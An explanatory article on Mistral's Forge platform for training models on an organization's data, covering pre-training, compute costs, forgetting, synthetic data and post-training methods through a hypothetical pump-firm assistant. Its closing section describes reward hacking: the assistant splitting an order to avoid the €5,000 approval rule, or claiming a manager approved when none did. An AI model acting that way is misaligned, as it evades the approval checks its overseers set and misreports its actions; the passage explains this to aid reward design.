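# Mistral Forge: a platform for training AI models on an organization's own data

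## What Mistral announced, and the basic ideas behind it

Mistral Forge is a platform for training AI models on an organization's own data. Mistral AI, a French developer of large language models (AI systems that take in text and produce text), launched it on 17 March 2026 at GTC, the chipmaker Nvidia's annual technology conference, in San Jose, California. Its customers are companies and governments, which supply manuals, computer code and records that never appeared on the public internet. Mistral provides the training software and, on request, researchers who join the customer's team.

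Mistral's news feed on launch day described Forge as a way for enterprises to build "frontier-grade AI models grounded in their proprietary knowledge". "Frontier-grade" has no agreed threshold and is best read as advertising, but the rest is a fair summary. The feed also confirms the launch date. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*, the fullest interview about the product, puts the launch a day too early.

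BusinessGhana's *Mistral bets on build your own AI as it takes on OpenAI*, a reprint of TechCrunch's launch article, opens with the sales argument for Forge, which is that most corporate AI projects fail because the models don't understand the business. According to this argument, models learn mostly from the internet, which doesn't include a company's decades of internal documents. Those documents are plainly not on the internet, but the article offers no figures to show that this is why most projects fail.

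### The company and its first customers

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch had worked at Google DeepMind, and the other two at Meta. The company became known for open-weight models, which other people can download and run on their own computers under a licence. The leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic run only on machines that those companies or their cloud partners control. But Mistral has also kept several of its models proprietary, including versions of its coding model Codestral.

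Mistral has a chatbot for the general public, Vibe (called Le Chat until May 2026), but most of its business is with large organizations. In *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, its September 2026 announcement of a €3 billion funding round, Mistral said it had more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus and the bank HSBC. On its home page, it adds NATO and more than 20 national government bodies. Much of the appeal to these customers is control. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reported that Mistral pitched its newest model to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. With Forge, Mistral extends this pitch from running a model on the customer's terms to training one.

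Six organizations had early access to Forge, and Mistral named them at the launch:

- ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print computer chips
- Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms equipment company
- the European Space Agency
- Reply, an Italian consulting company
- DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organization
- the Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX), which develops technology for Singapore's police and other public-safety services

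The list is strong for a new product, but ASML's inclusion is weaker evidence of demand than that of the other five. ASML led Mistral's September 2025 funding round, which valued the company at €11.7 billion, so it has a stake in Forge's success. Mistral's notice on the website of FCC Singapore, a business association, gives the two Singaporean agencies the central role, at least in its headline, *Mistral AI Launches Forge, a Sovereign AI Solution Born from Singapore Collaboration*.

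Marjorie Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer, told TechCrunch that the company expects further customers to include governments that want a model fitted to their language and culture, financial firms with heavy compliance duties, manufacturers, and technology companies that want a model tuned to their own code. Amazon's cloud division had already released a similar product with a similar name, Nova Forge, in December 2025.

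### What training changes

Suppose an engineering firm has built industrial pumps for forty years. It owns thousands of manuals, service bulletins and fault reports, full of part names and practices found nowhere else. One manual contains the instruction "Fit the Series 7 seal dry." Suppose also that nearly all published advice about seals recommends grease. A general-purpose model learns from public text, so it will tend to recommend grease too, which is wrong for a Series 7 pump.

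A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a fixed procedure for calculating with them. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words and on average a little shorter than an English word. Given the tokens so far, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, which is how a chatbot produces its answers.

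According to Mistral's October 2026 announcement of the preview version, its largest model, Mistral Large 4, has one trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any given token. The model is a mixture of experts, a design that saves computing by passing each token through only some of the parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights alone would fill two terabytes. No line in them can be read as "fit the seal dry", because whatever the model has learned about seals is spread over many numbers that are also used for other things.

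Pre-training is the stage that gives the weights most of their content. The software takes real text, has the model predict each next token, and compares the prediction with the token that really follows. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

loss = −ln(p)

If the model gives "dry" a probability of 2% after "Fit the Series 7 seal", the loss is about 3.9, compared with about 0.7 at a probability of 50%. The software then works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a tiny step that way. One sentence barely changes the weights, but over an enormous body of text the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning ability, because all of these help it predict the next token.

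This takes a great deal of computing when the model is large. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch over roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's AI chips, or about 5.8 million chip-hours. Smaller models need far less, but the figure gives an idea of how much computing goes into a model before any customer uses it.

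A model fresh from pre-training is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. If asked "How do I fit a Series 7 seal?", it may well continue with another question, since questions often come in lists. Post-training, which covers all the later stages that shape behaviour, deals with this. The pump firm could show the model technicians' questions with the answers its senior engineers would give, or mark which of two draft answers is better. It could also let the model attempt whole tasks, such as diagnosing a fault from a service log, and adjust the weights according to a score. This last method is reinforcement learning, and it matters most for agents, which are AI systems that use software tools and work through a task in several steps.

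Mistral's launch announcement follows the same order, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Mistral AI Reveals Frontier-Grade AI Models for Enterprise Workflows*. Pre-training on large internal datasets makes a model familiar with the organization's field, post-training refines it for particular tasks, and reinforcement learning aligns it with internal policies and improves agents' performance. Mistral lists reinforcement learning separately, though it is a kind of post-training. The training data includes documents, code, structured data and operational records, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Forge Transforms Proprietary Knowledge Into AI Models and Agents*.

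### Giving a model documents to read

The pump firm could leave the model's weights alone and supply the relevant manual page with each question, which is much simpler. Most companies that want a model to use their internal knowledge start with this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. When a technician asks about the Series 7 seal, a search program finds the right page in the manuals and adds its text to the model's input alongside the question. Because the input now includes the words "fit the Series 7 seal dry", the model is very likely to answer "dry".

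The search leaves the model's weights unchanged, so if it misses the page when the next technician asks, the model will go back to recommending grease. Training changes the weights once, which affects every later answer, including answers to questions that no single page covers. It takes computing time and expert labour, and when the firm revises the manual, the old instruction stays in the weights until somebody trains the model again.

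The useful distinction is between methods that train something, including fine-tuning and Forge, and methods that only change the model's input, such as RAG. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a modest set of examples. It changes the model's behaviour by adjusting its weights or by training a small set of added ones, and Forge itself includes several kinds of it. The TechCrunch article on the launch groups fine-tuning with RAG as methods that don't fundamentally retrain a model, and contrasts both with Forge. A trade-press report from the conference, *Mistral debuts Forge to bridge enterprise AI data gap*, likewise describes both as ways to layer data on top of an existing model. These descriptions are right for RAG, but they obscure the training involved in fine-tuning.

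Mistral can fairly say that Forge goes further than the fine-tuning service it sold before. Elisa Salamanca, its head of product, told VentureBeat that the old service, which relied on examples of good answers, got customers as far as a proof of concept. She said Forge packages the methods Mistral's scientists use for the company's own models: how to mix kinds of data, how to generate more data, how to spread a training run over many chips, and which settings have worked.

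### The six steps

On the product page, Mistral divides the work with Forge into six steps.

1. Data preparation: Forge generates synthetic training examples, including rare situations that real records hardly cover and cases that turn on a company policy.
2. Model training: the model learns the organization's language and concepts from large volumes of its documents and other unstructured data.
3. Model alignment: post-training with example answers, preferences and reinforcement learning fits the model's behaviour to the organization's standards.
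4. Evaluation: the customer tests the model against its own business goals and repeats the tests when data, prompts or model versions change.
5. Lifecycle management: Forge keeps track of every version of the models, datasets, training runs and settings, so that the customer can trace a change or go back to an earlier version.
6. Inference: the finished model answers requests, on the customer's own computers, in a private cloud or on Mistral's machines.

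On the product page, "alignment" means teaching a model an organization's own rules. In AI safety research, the word usually refers to the broader problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

The page describes the first step only as generating new examples. The pump firm would probably face a harder job before that, sorting its existing documents. Its forty years of manuals include bad scans, superseded editions and bulletins that contradict each other, and a model that trains on all of them will learn the contradictions too. Salamanca told VentureBeat that Forge also covers acquiring and curating data. She told TechCrunch that companies usually lack the expertise to build good evaluations and to judge whether they have enough data. Mistral's forward-deployed scientists, researchers who work inside a customer's team, are meant to supply that expertise.

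Evaluation is easy to underrate, but without a test set the pump firm would have no good way of telling whether the training it paid for had improved the model. Its senior engineers might write several hundred questions with known answers, including some about the Series 7 seal. If a later round of training, meant to improve fault diagnosis, makes the model start recommending grease again, the firm will see the error in the test results before a technician runs into it.

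Mistral also wants software to do some of the experts' work. Forge has interfaces that let AI agents, including Mistral's own Vibe, start training experiments, search for good settings, schedule jobs and generate synthetic data. At the launch, Salamanca said the company was already testing this.

### A contradiction in the coverage

The launch reports don't make clear whether a customer's model is trained from scratch or built from one of Mistral's existing models. *Mistral debuts Forge to bridge enterprise AI data gap* describes custom models "trained from scratch on their own proprietary data", but later says the platform draws on Mistral's library of open-weight models, including the compact Mistral Small 4. BusinessGhana's reprint likewise says that Forge differs from rival products because customers can train from scratch, then explains that they build their custom models using Mistral's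 existing ones. It also reports that Lacroix, the chief technology officer, said Forge can get more value out of those existing models. VentureBeat asks why a company would train its own model from scratch, but one of the first examples in its answer is Ericsson, which adapted an existing model, Codestral.

The two descriptions can't both be true of the same model. Training from scratch starts with random weights, while a model that starts as Mistral Small 4 has already been pre-trained at Mistral's expense. To train from scratch, the pump firm would have to assemble enough text to teach the model English and arithmetic before the model could learn anything about seals, whereas Mistral Small 4 lacks only knowledge of pumps.

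## Pre-training: starting from scratch or from an existing model

Pre-training from scratch and continued pre-training follow the same procedure from different starting points. In both, the software adjusts the weights to make the average next-token loss over a body of text as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/T) × Σ ln p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t = 1 to T

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, T for the number of tokens in the text, x_t for the token at position t, and p_θ for the probability the model gives that token given the tokens before it. The formula averages the loss from the Series 7 example over every token. McCormick (2025) notes that this works on raw, unlabelled text.

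Training from scratch starts θ at random values, so a model with a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens at first gives each token a probability of roughly 1 in 130,000, and its loss starts near ln(130,000), or about 11.8. Continued pre-training starts θ at the values from earlier training, so a model such as Mistral Small 4 might start at a loss of 2 or 3 on an English pump manual.

The field uses these terms loosely. *Continued Pretraining*, a guide from the training software maker Unsloth, gives "continued finetuning" as another name for continued pretraining. This may explain some of the confusion in the launch coverage.

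### Does Forge train models from scratch?

On the Forge product page, Mistral lists pre-training among the stages it supports but doesn't use the words "from scratch", so the term could mean training a new model or continuing to train an existing one. Its page on custom models is more explicit, offering everything "from fine tuning to full pre-training" and inviting customers to design and train new foundation models, which are general models that others can build on. eWeek's *Mistral Forge Gives Enterprises a New Way to Build Custom AI Models* (2026) lists full pre-training and continued pre-training as separate services. The software can clearly handle training from scratch, since Mistral trained Large 4 that way in the same environment it offers to Forge customers.

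The best evidence that a customer has trained a model from scratch comes from DSO, the Singaporean defence laboratory. In Mistral's customer story *Building sovereign defense AI*, DSO's head of language-model research, Hai Leong Chieu, describes a strategy of training models "from the ground up" so that the laboratory depends on no outside vendor. DSO and Mistral built a multilingual mixture-of-experts model with Mistral's in-house training software, which later became part of Forge. Mistral doesn't say explicitly that this model started from random weights, but that seems the most likely reading. DSO had already been pre-training its own models for years and came to Mistral for its experience with the mixture-of-experts design. HTX, the other Singaporean agency, both fine-tunes existing models and builds its own series, called Phoenix.

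The launch reports described models trained from scratch on a customer's own data, but none of Mistral's pages supports that combination. DSO's training data included language content from AI Singapore, a national research programme. Even Bloomberg, which trained its finance model BloombergGPT from scratch in 2023, took about half of the training text from general public datasets.

Most companies don't start from scratch. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) covers six companies that customize models, including Cisco, ByteDance and the information company Thomson Reuters. These teams generally test several open-weight models on their own work and build on the best one. Even Thomson Reuters, which owns several trillion tokens of content, far more than almost any other company could assemble, started from an existing model. Its technology chief identified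 that model as Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Thomson Reuters built its own AI model on Alibaba's Qwen* (Constantin, 2026).

The documents support a narrower claim than the phrase used in the press. Forge can train a model from scratch, and one experienced defence laboratory has very probably done so with the same software. A company like the pump firm would start from one of Mistral's existing models.

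### What the computing costs

A standard rule of thumb gives the computing that a training run needs:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Each active parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more operations per parameter.

A company with ten million documents of 1,000 tokens each would have 10 billion tokens. Suppose it continued pre-training a model with 6 billion active parameters, the figure VentureBeat gives for Mistral Small 4. One pass over the documents would take 6 × (6 × 10⁹) × 10¹⁰ = 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip would need 900,000 seconds, or 250 hours. Training the same model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens would take a thousand times as long.

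That speed is about 40% of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100, a widely rented chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The table uses both prices. Its first row is for the pump firm and assumes that the firm's manuals, bulletins and fault reports total 300 million tokens, about as much text as 3,000 ordinary books.

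| Training run | Tokens | Operations | GPU-hours | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, pump firm | 300 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 7.5 | $21–$26 |
| Continued, ten million documents | 10 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 250 | $685–$883 |
| From scratch | 10 trillion | 3.6 × 10²³ | 250,000 | $685,000–$883,000 |

These estimates are minimums, because the rule leaves out the extra computation that long documents require, and mixture-of-experts models often run below 40% of a chip's maximum speed because the chips pass tokens to each other. Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion parameters in total, and ordinary training keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each, so even a short run needs at least two dozen H100s at once. On 32 H100s, the 250 chip-hours would take about eight hours.

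In *ChipNeMo* (2023), an early industrial project, Nvidia researchers continued the pre-training of Meta's Llama 2 models on about 24 billion tokens, mostly internal chip-design documents and code. They reported that this took less than 1.5% of the computing needed to pre-train from scratch. That is consistent with the rule, which gives 1.2% because Meta had trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens.

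The bigger omission is the cost of everything other than the final training run. Thomson Reuters spent about $450,000 on its final run and about $40 million on the whole two-year project, according to *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (Gillin, 2026). The other 99% or so went on people, experiments and other computing.

### Why 10 billion tokens aren't enough on their own

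A large company could afford to train a mid-sized model from scratch, since the chips would cost under a million dollars. Finding enough text is harder, because the model in the example needs 10 trillion tokens and the company has a thousandth of that.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022) found that a training run uses computing power most efficiently at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. By that guideline, the company's 10 billion tokens alone would suit a model of 500 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Developers now train small models on far more tokens per parameter to make them more capable. Meta trained Llama 3, whose smallest version has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens.

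OpenAI's GPT-2, trained in 2019 on about 40 gigabytes of web pages (roughly 10 billion tokens), gives an idea of the result. It wrote fluent paragraphs but was poor at arithmetic and unreliable at answering questions. Its web pages also covered almost every subject, while ten million company documents repeat the same forms, product names and phrases. For example, the pump firm's manuals contain many torque settings but no explanation of fractions.

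Training on the same text repeatedly helps only for a while. To reach 10 trillion tokens, the model would have to go through the company's documents a thousand times, and it would be memorizing them long before that. When this happens, which is called overfitting, the loss keeps falling on the training text but starts to rise on similar text the model hasn't seen. In the experiments in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Maini and colleagues, 2026), overfitting began after about five passes when a model trained on specialist text alone.

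### Forgetting, and mixing in general text

Starting from an existing model solves the shortage of text but can damage abilities the model already has. The loss formula only measures how well the model predicts its current training text. If that text consists entirely of pump manuals, a change to the weights that improves the prediction of part names but damages the model's French will still lower the loss, so the training software will make that change. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, treats it as the main risk of continued pre-training.

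Lorica reports that Thomson Reuters first tried commercial models and simple fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The models got better at the targeted tasks and worse at others.

The usual remedy is to keep some general text in the training data, a practice known as replay. If a share r of the tokens is general text, the software in effect minimizes a weighted average:

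L = (1 − r) × L_company + r × L_general

If the general text includes French, a change that damages the model's French now raises the second term. Replay adds computing in proportion to the number of tokens replayed. With r = 10%, the run grows from the company's 10 billion tokens to 11.1 billion. With r = 50%, it grows to 20 billion, which doubles the computing in the table to 500 GPU-hours. At these prices, the extra GPU time hardly matters.

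Nobody has found one right value for r. *DACP* (2025), on a model for summarizing phone conversations, describes an even split, with 25 billion tokens each of domain and general text. Baek and colleagues tested 10% and 20%. Thomson Reuters trained on a mixture of 200 billion tokens, but Lorica doesn't give the share of general text. According to *Beyond Static Models*, researchers have fitted formulas that relate the mixture to the loss on both kinds of text, so a team can try several ratios before committing to a full run.

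Ideally, the replayed text would come from the base model's original training data, but most developers of open-weight models don't publish theirs. *DACP* instead used a random sample of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. Mistral knows what its own models trained on, which should help it choose a good mixture for Forge customers. This is probably a large part of the value of the "data mixing strategies" that Salamanca advertises, though Mistral has published no measurements of how well they limit forgetting.

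### Adding the company's text earlier

Baek and colleagues, at the data-curation company DatologyAI, tested whether specialist text works better when it is included in the original pre-training. They used three collections of about 300 million tokens each: chemistry, music in symbolic notation, and mathematical proofs. They pre-trained one group of 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of general text, and other models on the same total with 0.1% to 5% specialist text mixed in from the start. They then trained all the models on the specialist text alone until their loss on unseen specialist text stopped improving.

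At 5%, a model trains on the specialist collection about 33 times during pre-training (200 billion × 5% ÷ 300 million). The surrounding general text largely prevented the overfitting that this much repetition could cause. Early mixing lowered the final loss on unseen text by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. Models with early mixing matched the ordinary method's best result with between 1.4 and 1.75 times fewer pre-training tokens. Early mixing also raised accuracy by up to 6 percentage points on a test of mathematics problems and by up to 4 on a test of music theory. On proofs, a model with 1 billion parameters and early mixing beat a model with 3 billion trained the ordinary way, but in chemistry early mixing closed only 23% of the gap between the two sizes.

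The early-mixing models also forgot less. They entered the last stage with a lower loss on the specialist text, so their weights had to change less. Mixing 10% general text into the last stage, known as replay, helped the ordinary models, but they still did worse than early-mixing models without replay.

How much an organization would gain depends on how unusual its text is. In a second experiment, Baek and colleagues trained small English-to-Japanese translation models with varying amounts of ordinary Japanese text in the pre-training data. Cutting that text from 10% to 0.1% increased the benefit of adding translation examples early from about 2% to about 5%. Ericsson's internal programming language, which appears nowhere in public, is a better candidate than the pump firm's manuals, which are mostly plain technical English.

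The size of the collection also matters. With only 30 million tokens of music, mixing them in from the start of a long run caused overfitting. Starting with a model already trained on 180 billion general tokens worked better, with music making up 1% of the last 20 billion tokens, or about seven passes over the collection. With 3 million tokens, the same method required 67 passes and the model overfitted badly.

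To choose the share in advance, the team fitted a formula that splits the loss on unseen specialist text into two parts:

L_test = L_train + L_gap

The loss on the training text falls as training goes on, but the gap between it and the loss on unseen text grows with every repetition. Eventually the gap grows faster than the training loss falls, and the loss on unseen text starts to rise. Fitted only to runs with up to 5% music, the formula correctly predicted that a model trained on 10% music would start to overfit after about 70 billion tokens, or about 23 passes over the music data.

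These are careful experiments, but they don't show that the pump firm should pre-train its own model. Baek and colleagues trained all the 1-billion-parameter models on the same 200 billion tokens. A company today can start from a free model such as Llama 3, which was trained on 75 times as much data, and early mixing would have to produce better results than that approach. The smaller specialist model also saves money only with very heavy use. The team calculates that it becomes cheaper overall than a larger fine-tuned model after about 1 trillion tokens of use. If a technician's question and its answer take 2,000 tokens, the pump firm would break even after 500 million questions. DatologyAI also has a commercial interest in persuading companies to take more care over pre-training data.

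A middle option is to add the company's text before the base model's pre-training has finished, as in the 30-million-token experiment. The customer would need a copy of the model saved partway through pre-training, called a checkpoint. Lorica notes that Amazon's Nova Forge provides such checkpoints, but not how early in training they were saved. Mistral's product page for Forge mentions versioning of a customer's own models but not checkpoints from partway through the training of Mistral's models.

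### How much continued pre-training gains

Results for real models from 2025 and 2026 suggest useful but moderate gains. *Mistral Military 24B* is a defence model based on Mistral Small 3.1. Its developers continued the pre-training on openly available military texts in several languages, emphasizing French and NATO doctrine. They then merged the new weights with those of the instruction-following version of Small 3.1 so the model would work as an assistant. Its score on the Hard Mil Bench test rose from 50.9% to 57.6%, or about one more right answer in every fifteen questions.

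The developers also report that Mistral Small 4, without this extra training, does about as well on the same test. Mistral released Small 4 a year after Small 3.1. It has five times as many parameters in total but uses only a quarter as many for each token. In this case, waiting a year for the next general-purpose model would have improved the score about as much as the specialist training did. The developers could now repeat their training on Small 4 and might gain another few points.

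In Thomson Reuters' own tests, its model was broadly competitive with leading general-purpose models when all of them could search only the web, and equal or slightly better when it could use the company's legal content. Gillin reports no score for unmodified Qwen, so the tests don't show how much of this performance came from continued pre-training rather than from the base model, the post-training or the legal database. The company says it has used only about a tenth of its information so far.

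Mistral has published a direct comparison between adapting a model and training one from scratch, although not for language. Its Crash Dynamics model, previewed in December 2026, predicts how a car's structure deforms in a frontal collision. Mistral pre-trained it on 40,000 simulated crashes of eight vehicles. Adapting the model to simulations with a finer grid than any in its pre-training data took 18 times less data than training a new model from scratch. Mistral plans to let customers fine-tune the model on their own vehicles through Forge. The saving may be larger than it would be for a company's documents, because crashes follow the same physics in every car, but in both cases adaptation needs less data because the weights already contain most of what the new task requires.

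### Making more text from a small corpus

Many organizations have far fewer than 300 million tokens on the subject they care about. For example, the instruction to fit the Series 7 seal dry might appear in only one manual and two bulletins. Training repeatedly on those three documents teaches the model to recite them, but may not teach it to use the fact when a technician describes a leaking pump in different words.

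The usual solution is synthetic data. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang and colleagues at Stanford, 2024) introduced an influential method. A language model lists the people, things and ideas in a document, then writes new passages about how two or three of them are related, with the original document in its input. A manual that names 30 parts and procedures has 435 possible pairs, so even a short text can yield a lot of material. One passage might connect the Series 7 seal with grease, another with the warranty, and a third with the symptoms of a leak.

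The researchers tried this on 265 articles and books totaling only 1.3 million tokens, from which they generated more than 400 million tokens of new text. They continued pre-training Llama 3 8B on the new text, then asked it multiple-choice questions about the originals without giving it the documents. Accuracy rose from about 39% to about 56%. Continued pre-training on the original texts alone did not improve accuracy. However, the unmodified model beat the trained model's score when the unmodified model could look up relevant passages as it answered.

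Forge's tools for generating synthetic data are likely to matter more to the pump firm than the ability to train from scratch, but they also bring a risk. The model that writes the new passages will probably be biased towards grease too. If even a few per cent of those passages depart from the manual, the firm will be training its own model on the mistake it set out to correct, in hundreds of different wordings. The firm's engineers can't read 400 million tokens, but they can check a random sample and use software to find every passage that mentions both the Series 7 and grease.

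## Post-training: teaching behaviour by examples, preferences and rewards

The pump firm may also want a model that can take actions, such as an assistant for service technicians with four internal tools for searching the manuals, checking stock, asking a branch manager for approval and ordering parts. Any order above €5,000 needs a manager's approval. When a technician asks for six rotors at €1,200 each, the assistant should check stock, request approval and wait for it before placing the order. Continued pre-training on the firm's documents might teach the model the rule, but it gives the model no practice in following it.

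Mistral's Forge product page lists several methods that could teach this behaviour: supervised fine-tuning, LoRA, direct preference optimization, reinforcement learning and distillation. VentureBeat also mentions a variant called ODPO.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs example requests paired with the desired responses. For the assistant, each response is a full record of the right steps, including every tool call with its part number and quantity. The training software uses the same next-token loss as in pre-training but counts only the tokens of the response:

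L_SFT(θ) = −Σ ln π_θ(y*_t | x, y*_1, …, y*_{t−1})

x is the request, y* is the example response, and π_θ is the probability the model gives each token. π_θ is the same as p_θ in the pre-training formula, but post-training papers usually write it as π, for "policy". Full fine-tuning can change every weight.

A few thousand examples can be enough. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used 5,000 for each of four real customer tasks. They work at Baseten, which runs and trains models for other companies. A model drafted the response in each example, an evaluator explained what was wrong with it, and the model revised it until it passed the customer's test. The pump firm could do the same, so its engineers wouldn't have to write thousands of records by hand.

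Repeating the examples helped much less than adding new ones. After about two passes, the loss on unseen examples began to rise, the judged quality of the responses stopped improving, and the models got worse at following general instructions.

SFT's main weakness is that the examples normally show only correct steps. If the assistant looks up the wrong part number, its training hasn't covered that situation, and it may go on to order the wrong part. The firm can add examples of recovering from mistakes, but it has to guess which mistakes the model will make.

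### LoRA

Full fine-tuning takes a lot of memory, because the software has to store extra numbers for every weight it trains. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to some of the model's matrices, the rectangular tables in which it stores most of its weights:

W′ = W + BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. B normally starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. Most implementations also multiply BA by a constant.

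Mistral's technical paper *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters, in which some matrices measure 14,336 by 4,096 and so have 58.7 million weights each. At rank 64, B and A together have 64 × (14,336 + 4,096) = 1.18 million weights, or 2% as many. The firm can keep this correction, called an adapter, in a separate file and load different adapters onto the same base model for different jobs.

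In SFT, LoRA reduces loss almost as much as full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues compared the two methods in 72 matched pairs of runs, on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in every pair, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the reduction in loss. Increasing the rank beyond about 64 brought no further gain. Loss tracked the judged quality of the responses only imperfectly.

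Some older comparisons probably underestimated LoRA because they used the wrong learning rate, the setting that determines how far each training step moves the weights. In the Baseten experiments, LoRA's best rate was about 33 times that of full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by about two percentage points at classifying prompts by safety until the researchers tuned both learning rates. Over 15 runs of each method, LoRA then averaged 84.45% and full fine-tuning averaged 84.07%.

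The results for reinforcement learning are less consistent. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that LoRA performs about as well as full training even at very low ranks. One plausible reason is that a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information per attempt, so the adapter has little to store. But in *Judging the Judges* (2026), which used AI models to score answers during training, full training reached 0.330 with the best scoring method, while LoRA reached 0.295 with that method and with two weaker ones. This suggests that the adapter's capacity limited the result. The pump firm should probably start with LoRA and pay for full training only if better data or scoring stops helping.

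### Preference pairs: DPO and ODPO

Comparing two responses is often easier than writing an ideal one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a request, a chosen response and a rejected one. For the six rotors, the chosen response requests approval and the rejected one places the order immediately. AWS's *DPO*, a guide for users of Amazon's cloud, recommends the method when a model must avoid specific undesirable behaviours, which fits the approval rule well.

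*MINT* (2026), which applies DPO to conversations with several goals, writes out the loss. For a single pair it is:

L_DPO = −ln σ( β ln[π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β ln[π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

The chosen response is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model taken before this stage, usually after SFT. Each fraction measures how much more likely a response has become since then. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

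At the start, both fractions equal 1, so the loss is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. With β = 0.1, if training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two fractions, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. The pairs also go out of date as the assistant's behaviour changes. If the assistant stops skipping approval but starts requesting it and then ordering before the manager has replied, the old pairs won't help much.

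ODPO in Forge almost certainly stands for online DPO, as it does in Mistral's paper *Ministral 3*, and this method addresses the second problem. During training, the current model generates two new responses to each request, and a second model, trained to predict preferences, ranks them. The pairs therefore reflect the model's latest mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) uses the same abbreviation for a different method, which requires a wider gap when one response is much better than the other.

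Mistral's version also weights each comparison by the ranking model's confidence. If the ranking model gives response A an 80% chance of being better, A counts as the winner with a weight of 0.8 and B with a weight of 0.2. A response stuck in an endless loop automatically loses. The model being trained can run tools while it writes, which Mistral says improved its use of them. Mistral found that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than SFT or ordinary DPO, but it needs more computing, and the firm would need a ranking model that can apply its approval rule.

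### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs tasks and a way to score attempts, but no example responses. The assistant might try the rotor request eight times in a test copy of the firm's ordering system. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give the basic loss:

L_RL(θ) = −E[ A(x, y) ln π_θ(y|x) ], where the model itself generates y

E stands for the average over many attempts. A is the advantage, which is how an attempt scored compared with other attempts at the same task. Mistral trains its reasoning models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). In the standard version, if two of the eight attempts pass with a score of 1 and six fail with 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each pass an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes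 the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so Mistral removes very easy and very hard problems from its training set. For the same reason, it helps to start with some SFT, since RL can't reward the assistant for requesting approval if it never does so.

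RL is especially useful for agents because the model practises whole tasks and deals with the consequences of its own mistakes. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* credits three more weeks of RL with raising the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from 28% to 41%. The model also wrote 30% fewer tokens. On the broader Coding Agent Index, Mistral reported 49.8% at the preview and 48% after the extra training. These two figures may not be comparable, because the first came from private testing before the index's new test software was public.

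### Building a reward from the firm's own tests

Programmers already write automatic tests for code, so a coding model's reward is partly ready-made. The pump firm would have to write its own checks:

- The assistant ordered the right part in the right quantity.
- It obtained approval before placing any order above €5,000.
- It didn't ask for approval when none was needed.
- Its final message told the technician accurately what had happened.

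Software can check the first three against the ordering system's records. The last probably needs another language model as a judge. For general tasks in *Ministral 3*, Mistral had a judge check each response against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and set the reward to the fraction of criteria met. Here, an attempt that skipped approval could still score 0.75 under that method, so the firm should instead give zero to any attempt that breaks the rule.

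Even then, the model may find ways to score well without doing the job, which is called reward hacking. It could split the €7,200 order into two of €3,600 so that neither needs approval. If the judge reads only the final message, the model could learn to say that the manager has approved the order without asking the manager. If every training task involves an expensive order, the model can get full marks by requesting approval for everything, and in real use managers would have to approve even the smallest orders. None of this requires intent, since training reinforces whatever scores well. Judges can also reward answers for being long, and *Judging the Judges* mentions a tendency towards "length-hacking" in its own training.

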